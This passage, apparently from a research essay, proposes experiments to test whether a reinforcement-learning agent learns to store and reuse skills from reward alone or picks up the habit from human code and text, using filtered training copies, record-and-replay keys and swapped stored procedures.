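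To test for that habit, researchers would need to control the training data. They could train two copies of a medium-sized model, one on ordinary text and code and the other on the same material without skill libraries, agent records or advice on reusing code. Both would then practise the games with the same reward. Ordinary functions are too common to remove completely from code, so a third agent should learn from the games alone, with no human text. It would have keys, in place of an interpreter, that record a series of moves and replay it with adjustments for colour. It would get no reward for using them. The keys would still be designed in, but the agent would have to discover which moves were worth recording.

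An agent can save a procedure to a file without using it later. To test whether the agent uses it, the researchers would change the stored procedure partway through a new game so that it opens a different lock, then check whether the agent ends up at that lock. In other games, they would delete the procedure or replace it with an irrelevant one of the same length. They would also compare learning on games with the familiar lock and games with a new one, counting the computation spent on writing and testing skills, since the benefit of discovering options must also outweigh the computation it takes.

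Suppose the copy trained on filtered text saved nothing at first but began to store and reuse the lock procedure after practising with the neutral prompt. It would then have learned to make skills from reward, with at most some help from ordinary code. If only the copy trained on ordinary text stored and reused the procedure, it would have picked up the habit from human examples, even if it used the skills very well. If the agent trained without any human text learned to record the procedure, that would be the clearest case of an agent deciding for itself which small actions to combine into a larger one.
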